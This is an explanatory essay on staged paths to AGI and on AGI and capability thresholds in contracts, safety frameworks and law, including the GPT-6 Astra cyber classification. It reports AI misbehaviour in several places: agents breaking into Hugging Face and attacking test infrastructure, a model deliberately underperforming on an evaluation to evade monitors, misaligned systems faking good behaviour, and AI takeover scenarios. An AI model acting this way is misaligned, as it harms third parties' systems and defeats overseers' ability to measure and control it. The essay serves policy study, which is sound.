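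The present doesn't fit any of the paths neatly. More than a billion people ask ChatGPT for information and advice, which could be the start of the third path, but most firms report that AI hasn't affected their profits. If AI research became fully automated in 2027, AGI might well arrive in an economy that AI had barely changed. AI companies have some control over the order. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Kokotajlo said the companies plan to automate AI research first so that they can go faster.

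### From adequacy to supremacy

Ajeya Cotra of METR defines the stages of automation by asking what would happen if all the people in an industry stopped working. Farm output would fall to zero today, as it would have in the year 1000, because tractors and harvesters still need people to run them. In an early 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, she described three milestones beyond this stage.

Suppose an AI company's normal rate of progress is 100. At *adequacy*, AI can just about keep the research going alone, so removing the humans leaves 5 instead of 0. At *parity*, the company would miss its AI more than its people. Removing the humans leaves 40, while removing the AIs leaves 30. At *supremacy*, removing the humans leaves 105, because they now only get in the way. Chess has already reached this point. (The losses at parity are 60 and 70, which add up to more than 100 because people and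 AI make each other more productive.)

A company can reach parity without its research becoming much faster. In this example research is much faster, since the company makes progress 3.3 times as fast as its people could alone. But if a shortage of computing power limits everyone, removing the humans might cut the rate of progress from 100 to 85, and removing the AIs might cut it to 80. The company would still be at parity, though AI would have made its research only 25% faster. Cotra expects a much larger speedup because a company at parity would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands.

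She applies the three milestones to both AI research and AI production, making six in total. Production covers everything needed to build and run AI, including chip factories, their equipment and power stations. She thought AI was probably not yet adequate at research, because teams of agents would get badly stuck within weeks, but she expected it to be adequate within a couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy less than a year after that.

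Production would come next. Cotra expects the AI that emerges from this process to need far less data than today's systems to learn new skills, including how to control robots, run mines and make chips. The remaining work would mainly be installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Once AI reached production supremacy, involving people would hinder any physical goal with a measurable outcome, including winning a war. AI could then easily take over the world if it wanted to.

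Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives Cotra's median dates as early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity. Its own medians, for slightly different milestones, are early 2031 and late 2034.

The gaps between such median dates can make a rapid series of changes look slow, because delays add up. Suppose two steps follow one another and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years. The median date for finishing the first is two years from now, and the median date for finishing both is seven years from now. The second step therefore appears to take five years, though its median length is two. In Redwood Research's forecasts, the median dates for research parity and for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks are about 3.5 years apart, but the median estimate of the time between them is about 1.75 years.

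### An AI population without people

In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a separate milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. This would be a group of AI systems with enough chips, factories, power stations and robots to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. They would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. Cotra cares about this milestone because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself.

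When a self-sufficient AI population emerges depends on what people do with AI as well as what AI can do. Even if AI could run a power station, the owners might keep their human crew, and there might then be no robots on site to take over if the crew died. Cotra expected the AI industry to automate within about two years of having the capability, because it is lightly regulated and keen on new technology. She thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

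The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance that AI will no longer need humans within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he allows a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee argue mostly about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because their brains are bad. Lee thinks their bodies, especially their hands, are also far from good enough, and that the robots break down too often and cost too much to repair.

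The number of robots is a problem too. If factories make 10,000 humanoids this year and double their output every year, they will have made about 10 million within ten years. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI, so 10 million robots might be nearly enough if specialised machines did much of the work. Lee has in mind 100 million to a billion robots, which would take another three to seven years.

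That calculation assumes robots never wear out. If each lasted a year, only about 5 million would be working at the end of the decade, and if each lasted a week, about 100,000. This is a good reason to take Lee's worry about repairs as seriously as the production figures.

Robot output may not keep doubling, either. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* points out that fast growth is easy from a tiny base, and that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Still, output is growing faster than it did for many other products at a similar stage.

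Lee also doubts that AI would know enough. If everyone in the chip industry vanished, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of what the workers know isn't in any textbook. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge by then, since automating the work is profitable, and that a capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Lee's point is stronger for a small supplier of an obscure part than for a leading chip factory, where automation would bring large profits.

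Above all, Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire someone for the rest. A specialised machine with a human helper is usually cheaper than a humanoid that can do everything, and the helper has to be on site, for example at a mine in Chile. This makes full self-sufficiency look distant, but an AI takeover might not require it. Cotra points out that if AI depended on only a few hundred or a few thousand people, it might manage with willing or coerced helpers. She wants researchers to track how many people AI needs. Lee thinks that number would stay well above a few thousand for a long time.

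### The moving dates of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a much faster sequence, which starts with programming. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* quotes its four milestones. The first is a superhuman coder, which can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than the best human at AI research. The fourth is superintelligence, defined as AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

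When the scenario came out, its writers considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later. In December 2025 they moved the dates even later. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that their new model predicted superintelligence in 2034, and that Kokotajlo thought things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

By April 2026, forecasts were getting earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This is easier to achieve than a superhuman coder, because AI can be worth more than the engineers while still being bad at some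 of their tasks. Comparing these dates with older forecasts for a superhuman coder therefore makes progress look a little faster than it was.

These forecasts relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need to succeed at three-year tasks 80% of the time, but he lowered the task length to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. Since he expected the horizon to double every four months, that change alone would move his forecast about six months earlier.

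The time horizon required for an automated coder was hard to determine. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to one. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up those companies' engineers, and came to prefer those based on the speed-up.

The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. They now describe the milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. This is very close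 to Cotra's research parity, which she had expected in 2030.

They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. If that is right, removing the AIs would leave 59 in Cotra's example. For Anthropic to reach parity at its present speed-up, AI would have to manage more than 59 without any human researchers, and METR's estimate doesn't show whether it can.

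The estimate is also very uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the total acceleration, and Anthropic reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors, though they doubted any would undermine their main conclusions. Their forecast has moved back by years and then forward again within twelve months, so it deserves some caution, even if each change had good reasons.

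### Which stages could anyone observe?

In July 2024, OpenAI showed its staff a simpler scale with five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Reasoners solve problems about as well as a highly educated person, agents act on a user's behalf, innovators help invent things, and AI at the fifth level can do the work of an organisation. OpenAI placed itself at the first level and thought it was close to the second.

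OpenAI's levels need not come in order. The protein program AlphaFold 2 appeared two years before ChatGPT, so in one field AI helped with discovery before it could chat. OpenAI presumably meant more general systems, but in a field where answers are easy to check, even a general system might help to invent things before anyone trusts it to act alone in an office. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI avoids some of this problem by rating generality separately from performance.

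| Scheme | Could outsiders observe the stages? | Must they come in this order? | What do they describe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's three paths | Mostly, though perhaps late | No | The world |
| Cotra's six milestones | Rarely | Yes within research and within production, but not between them | AI systems and their workplaces |
| Self-sufficient AI | Partly, by counting the people AI still needs | It has only one stage | AI systems and the industry that supports them |
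| *AI 2027* | Only with the companies' help | Yes | AI systems |
| OpenAI's five levels | Loosely | No | AI systems |

Cotra's milestones have to come in order within one industry. AI can't reach parity, where it is more valuable than people, unless it can achieve something without them, which is adequacy. In *AI 2027*, each definition more or less includes the one before, since an AI better than people at every cognitive task is also better at AI research. So the stages arriving in the predicted order won't be evidence for either forecast. The riskier predictions are the time between stages and Cotra's claim that research comes before production.

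The stages are harder to observe. No company will dismiss its researchers as a test, and Cotra expects adequacy to pass unnoticed because nobody would hand research to an AI that could barely do it. Companies can briefly observe work without AI during a day-long outage, and work without people when an office closes for a holiday while its agents keep running. But both periods are too short to show much, since agents might take weeks to get stuck.

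Stages in the wider economy are visible, but they can shift as AI improves. In 2023, Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* gave the example of public software projects, which keep lists of improvements that users want. One could measure AI by the share of listed requests it can handle, but once it has dealt with the easy ones, only those it can't handle remain, and its score stays near zero however good it gets. Counting the share of finished requests that AI completed avoids this problem. Occupations also shift, because accountants will spend more time on whatever AI can't do, and there may never be a day on which AI does the job that accountants had in 2023.

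### Is a ladder just one threshold with more rungs?

A critic could fairly object that a sequence like this is the single-threshold view divided into more steps. In *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder matters mainly because it helps build a superhuman researcher, which helps build superintelligence. If the whole sequence took a year, people outside the AI companies would experience it as one enormous change.

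A single ladder of milestones also obscures how uneven AI's abilities are. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* points out that a superhuman coder has to beat engineers at every part of their work, so the milestone measures the AI's weakest necessary skill. AI might transform most programming years before it reaches that first milestone, and that change wouldn't appear on the ladder.

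Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* instead divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. The ratings would show AI doing well at some tasks while others stayed at zero. This approach doesn't require deciding which task matters most, but Epoch AI calls the list a first attempt, and the ratings are its staff's judgements.

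The best defence of treating AGI as a ladder of stages is that the stages may be far apart. Lee can imagine AI having all the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, while the world still lacks the robots to do without people. If that lasted for decades, automating thought and automating physical work would be separate transformations, with time for elections, strikes and new laws between them. Cotra's median dates for research parity and production parity are about two and a half years apart, and she may expect a shorter gap, because the difference between two medians can differ from the median gap. Few governments could pass and enforce a major law in that time, so most people would find it hard to tell the two transformations apart.

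## What happens when contracts and safety rules depend on a threshold?

Greg Brockman welcomed the world to the AGI era in September 2026. A year earlier, that statement could have started a dispute over billions of dollars, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, depended on when AGI arrived. The two companies tried to make that arrangement work for almost seven years before they abandoned it. Meanwhile, AI developers and regulators wrote safety rules around narrower thresholds, which have proved easier to use, though people still argue about when a model has crossed one.

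### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the licences were meant to pay for building AGI. The deal excluded AGI itself, consistent with the promise in OpenAI's charter that AGI would benefit all of humanity. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI later explained that its nonprofit board, which then had six members, would decide when the company had reached AGI.

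The board would have needed a definition of AGI, and OpenAI had published two. Its charter referred to most economically valuable work, while the 2019 announcement described a system that masters more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. A system could meet the 2019 description by excelling at a dozen academic subjects and still do very little of the world's paid work.

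In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by profit. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but they depend on prices, competitors and the cost of chips as well as on ability. The test could therefore count an advertising program that earned $100 billion as AGI and exclude an AGI sold at cost. Because the test was whether systems *could* generate the profits, the two companies could also disagree about whether it had been met long before the profits were earned.

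OpenAI and Microsoft also had opposite interests, because reaching AGI would let OpenAI limit Microsoft's access to its future technology. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer, and that some Microsoft executives had always considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed self-proclaimed AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to Slashdot's *What is AGI?* Either side may have been sincere, but each held the opinion that benefited it financially, and there was no agreed evidence to show which was right.

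In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This took the final decision away from OpenAI, which stood to gain from it, but didn't specify what the panel should look for. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that the companies had published no criteria and named no members. The money at stake would have made the panel's job harder. If OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion a year, for example, each month of deliberation would have been worth $500 million to Microsoft.

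The October agreement also reduced the number of rights that depended on AGI, and the next agreement, in April 2026, removed AGI from the published terms. The table compares the terms announced in OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026).

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
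| Sale of OpenAI's models through other cloud companies | Restricted until AGI | Allowed |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 if that is sooner | Not mentioned |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. A date is a much better trigger for a payment, since neither company can make 2030 come sooner or dispute whether it has arrived.

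But a date can't serve the clause's original purpose, which was to keep AGI out of Microsoft's licence. The licence now covers the models OpenAI builds through 2032, even if one of them is a superintelligence. The companies had already given up most of that protection in October 2025, when they extended the licence to models built after AGI. By then the trigger mainly determined who got paid, and a date works well for that.

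### How a capability threshold works

A safety rule can't use dates in the same way, because the danger depends on what a model can do. Developers have instead defined capability thresholds, most of which cover a single kind of danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement.

OpenAI starts with a severe harm and works back to the ability that would make it likely. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

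The company then tests the model with automated benchmarks and with experts who try to draw out its full abilities. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At the High level, the safeguards have to be in place before release. The Critical level also requires them during development, because a model that good at hacking could do damage from inside the company. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for the Critical level, so its rule was to halt development of any such model until it had.

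This procedure resolves two of the problems that made the AGI clause fail. It is clear who decides, and the definition refers to particular tests. But the company that judges the model also wants to sell it, so it still has a conflict of interest.

### Astra goes from possible to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This was a preliminary assessment and not yet a classification, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI still paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's reasoning whenever it acted as an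 agent.

OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and the company's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and it took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

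This is far better evidence than anyone has offered for AGI, but applying the definition still required judgement, because it refers to "many" critical systems and the published examples mostly concern one browser and one operating system. OpenAI seems to have chosen the cautious interpretation, which was probably sensible.

OpenAI released Astra two days later, having judged its safeguards sufficient. In one set of tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with ten tries would still get past the refusals at least once about 59% of the time. Attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses software to block suspicious requests and monitors risky users more closely. But the hardest judgement now is whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and people may disagree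 about that even when they agree that the model is Critical.

During the 25 days in which Astra was only possibly Critical, OpenAI strengthened its protections and delayed some training. It announced the classification and the adequacy of the safeguards in the same post. The early warning may have given the company time to prepare, as it should, or the company may have put off a classification that would have required it to halt. The published dates fit both explanations, and outsiders would need access to the company's internal results to tell which is right.

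Anthropic has separate levels for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached CB-2. A model can help an expert team a great deal without helping it create a new kind of weapon. The threshold determines which rules apply, but a model just below it can still be dangerous.

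Separate levels for skills such as hacking and biology suit AI because its abilities are uneven. With a single grade, someone would have to decide whether great skill at hacking makes up for weakness in biology. The delayed retests that Reynolds proposes for AGI also matter less here, because a hacker needs an attack to work only once.

### Noisy tests and full marks

Even a narrow test has a margin of error. Suppose a threshold is a 50% success rate on 20 hacking tasks, each attempted once. A model with a true success rate of 40% will still reach it about a quarter of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% will miss it about one time in eight. Adding tasks reduces this error, but it doesn't help if the test understates what the model can do. Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, and an attacker might find better settings than the company's testers did.

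A model might also hide its abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without the monitors noticing. OpenAI also found that Astra generally respected its restrictions better than Sol. Still, if models get better at hiding what they can do, a low score becomes weaker evidence that a model is below a threshold.

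Tests also become less useful as models improve. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning the best models all score too highly for the test to separate them. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench showed that it was very good, but a model twice as good would have scored the same. Testers can keep some questions secret and regularly write new ones, as OpenAI did with its 20 recent flaws, but they have to keep doing so as long as models improve.

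Developers often respond to this uncertainty by applying safeguards early. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold for weapons. Late that year, OpenAI wrote that it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High' levels" in cybersecurity (OpenAI's post on cyber resilience). This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model is safe. But if a company treats every new model as High, the safeguards become standard and the threshold no longer distinguishes between models.

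The most serious incident of the summer happened before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of their hacking skills. In later simulations of that kind of test, without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure 56% of the time, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. A threshold based only on capability doesn't reflect this difference in behavior.

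### Counting computation instead

Lawmakers also need to know which companies a rule covers before anyone has tested a model. The EU's AI Act therefore relies on training computation, and presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law sets its threshold ten times higher.

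Training computation is a useful proxy for capability because a company can estimate the total before training starts, and an inspector could check it from records of the chips used and the hours they ran. Microsoft and OpenAI's October 2025 contract limited the computation Microsoft could use if it tried to build AGI with OpenAI's technology before anyone had declared AGI. The agreement still depended on AGI, but the companies chose a number of operations for a limit that they might have to enforce.

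Training computation becomes a worse proxy for a model's ability over time. If better algorithms achieve the same result with a third of the computation each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, matching a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today will take about 4 × 10^23 in three years, far below the threshold. Much of a model's ability also comes from what happens after the main training, including how long it reasons before it answers. The threshold can also include models that are no longer among the most capable. By Davidson's estimate, GPT-4's training took three times the EU's limit, so the presumption would cover a model that is now more than three years old and well behind the best.

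The Act allows for some of this. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model isn't dangerous. Computation is therefore best used as a first filter, followed by capability tests for models above the threshold. The European rules work roughly this way, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's own risk assessments to the categories those rules cover, such as cyberattacks.

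OpenAI has since proposed a different general measure, perplexity, which would measure the result of training rather than the input. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so a lower figure is better. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed level, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

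OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 8 on a text. If another model divides the same text into twice as many pieces and predicts the whole equally well, its perplexity is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from the company's internal code.

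### Lines that move

Companies often revise their thresholds as their models approach them. In August, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra neared the Critical level (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The April 2025 version already let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*). A critical review of that version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that it wasn't much of a commitment because it mostly left out how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

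Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that it had dropped this pledge and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

A reasonable argument for that condition is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But a company is least likely to have a significant lead in a close race, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners, so the condition removes the obligation when it would matter most. According to InfoCom, Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. So a company can slow down without a rule that forces it to, but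 outsiders can't rely on it to do so.

Some revision of thresholds is healthy, because those written in 2023 were guesses about systems that didn't exist yet, and developers should learn from building those systems. A revision deserves more trust if the company makes it before knowing whether its next model will cross the threshold than if the company announces it along with a product that the old rule would have delayed.

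### The cost of being early or late

Sarma and colleagues argue that the right trigger for a policy depends on its purpose. Security measures should take effect as soon as someone demonstrates a dangerous capability, before the model is released, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Retraining schemes and unemployment support can wait until jobs and wages visibly change. Support for research and education should continue steadily, regardless of beliefs about AGI.

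Suppose safeguards cost *C* whether or not they turn out to be necessary, and going without them causes losses of *L* if the danger is real. The safeguards are worthwhile when the probability of danger is greater than *C*/*L*. If the losses would be 50 times the cost of the safeguards, any probability above 2% is enough, which is why "cannot rule out" is a reasonable trigger for hacking or biological weapons. If the losses would be only a quarter more than the cost of the safeguards, it makes sense to wait until the probability exceeds 80%.

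Anyone can make *C*/*L* as small as they like by imagining a big enough disaster, so this reasoning can justify almost any precaution, as Sarma and colleagues warn. The harms of acting too early are also hard to see. Strict rules may favour large companies that can afford lawyers, or prevent useful research without anyone knowing what was lost. A late trigger works only if the response is ready. A government can wait for unemployment to rise before it pays out more, but it may need years to pass the law and build the payment system.

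They are also wary of trip wires that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and outgrown benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They prefer triggers that make people reassess their plans, for example when AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. But a reassessment made under the same commercial pressure as before can end in a decision to do nothing. A compromise would be to automate minor, reversible steps, such as telling regulators or bringing in outside testers, and leave major ones, such as stopping a project, to people who can weigh the circumstances.

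### Do narrow thresholds amount to governance by stages?

Safety rules depend to some extent on thresholds for specific capabilities. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and rated one Critical in September, and each level brought stricter safeguards. Biology has its own levels and timetable. OpenAI could apply these safeguards without anyone agreeing on whether AGI had arrived or ever would.

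The seven months between those two designations suggest that each stage may be short. Governing by stages works only if people can write and test the rules for the next level before a model reaches it. OpenAI's framework had existed since December 2023, yet the company was still strengthening its safeguards for the Critical level in the weeks after it suspected Astra had reached it. In November it added another kind of stage. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), every frontier model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. These reviews also consider how a model behaves, so they can hold back a model that has crossed no new capability threshold.

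The same frameworks can accommodate the single-threshold view. OpenAI counts AI self-improvement as Critical when AI can fully automate AI research. The signs would be a superhuman research agent or progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. At that pace a new generation of models might take only four weeks, so waiting three months to confirm it would allow about three more generations. AI research might also cross the feedback threshold before it is fully automated. If one threshold does matter more than all the others, a company using this definition could easily recognise it too late.

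If AGI arrives through a series of slow changes, the thresholds have a different gap, because OpenAI tracks only dangers whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A gradual loss of work for young programmers and accountants would probably not qualify, however many people it affected.

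## How should preparation differ under each picture?

Companies use capability thresholds to decide when to add safeguards to a model. The thresholds are much less useful for deciding what governments, researchers and businesses should do in the years before that, and the best advice depends on which picture of AI is right.

In November 2025, OpenAI described two schools of thought in *AI progress and recommendations*. The first holds that AI resembles the printing press or the internet, so people have time to adapt and ordinary policymaking works. Under this view, governments should encourage innovation, protect the privacy of conversations with AI and guard against misuse. The second holds that superintelligence develops and spreads faster than any earlier technology. For that case, OpenAI recommended most of the same measures, plus close cooperation between developers and several governments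 on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. It doubted that typical regulation would achieve much.

This division is convenient for OpenAI, since neither school, as the company described it, leads to much ordinary regulation of AI developers. It also groups a single threshold with a fast series of changes, although the two call for different preparation.

### Before the threshold

If one level of AI capability matters far more than the rest, a mistake at that level may be impossible to correct, so it makes sense to do most safety work before AI reaches it. But researchers learn the most about dangerous models by studying capable ones, which exist only shortly before the threshold.

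In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), used this point to explain why he had changed his mind about slowing down. He wrote that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. He compared studying the models of that period to learn about the risks of later ones to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the danger.

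If he is right, a year's delay is much more useful near the threshold than far from it. But nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, so a slowdown could start too late to help, or so early that it uses up political support to gain time researchers can't use.

Forethought considers preparing to automate safety research especially important if an intelligence explosion comes suddenly. Suppose making advanced AI safe takes ten years of research at today's pace, but AI reaches the threshold in one year. Safety research would then have to go ten times as fast, which requires automating 90% of it under the weak-link formula. Companies could prepare by collecting problems for AI to work on, building tests for the answers and reserving chips for the research.

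The last 10% might be the hardest, because it probably includes deciding whether to trust the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that human oversight breaks down once AI can behave badly in ways people don't notice, and that a misaligned system might fake good behaviour during training. People couldn't trust such a system to inspect its successor. Automation is safest where people can check a result without trusting whoever produced it. For example, an AI that finds a hole in a monitoring program can demonstrate it, whereas people would have to take an AI's word that another model has no hidden goals.

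### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about automated AI research. They warned that AI might improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

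The letter's signatories wanted mechanisms ready for later use and took no position on slowing down now, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) overstated this request, describing the letter as a call to help slow the release of the most advanced models. The narrower request probably made the letter easier to sign, since people who disagree about when to slow down can still agree that there should be a way to do it.

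The signatories blamed competitive pressure for the lack of unilateral restraint. Suppose two countries are racing and care only about winning without a disaster. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning and the chance of a disaster is 5%, so each has a 47.5% chance of winning safely. If one cuts corners, its chance of winning rises to 70% and the chance of a disaster to 20%, which gives it a 56% chance of winning safely. If both cut corners, they are equally likely to win again, but each has only a 40% chance of winning safely. Both countries would prefer that both be careful than that both cut corners, but each has a reason to cut corners unless it can see what the other is doing.

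Amodei's September plan starts with that problem. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working in their offices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would help, because some of these agreements might otherwise be illegal. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. His proposal doesn't halt training, and Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access.

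Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

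Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. According to AFP, he had already told a podcast in July that companies might have to slow down to let society "harden", but that they would have to avoid any appearance of collusion. OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. By December, though, the blogger thezvi was complaining in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies had not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. If that is right, it weakens the rest of the plan, which depends on outsiders being able to verify what companies do.

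In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI self-improvement (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). One possible limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop a better one (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

Such a wait would have the most effect when AI progress is fastest. If building a new generation takes six months, a 90-day wait would cut the number of generations from two a year to about 1.3. If it takes four weeks, the wait would cut the number from 13 to about three. A company could complete at most about four generations a year, however fast the research became, which would rule out the ever-shorter intervals in Eth and Davidson's model. But the rule wouldn't limit how much each generation improved on the last, and companies could keep doing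 research with the previous model while they waited.

Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. A ban avoids the question of how fast AI can safely advance, but it brings back the problem of defining a threshold. Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", and regulators would need to recognise such a system before anyone had finished building it.

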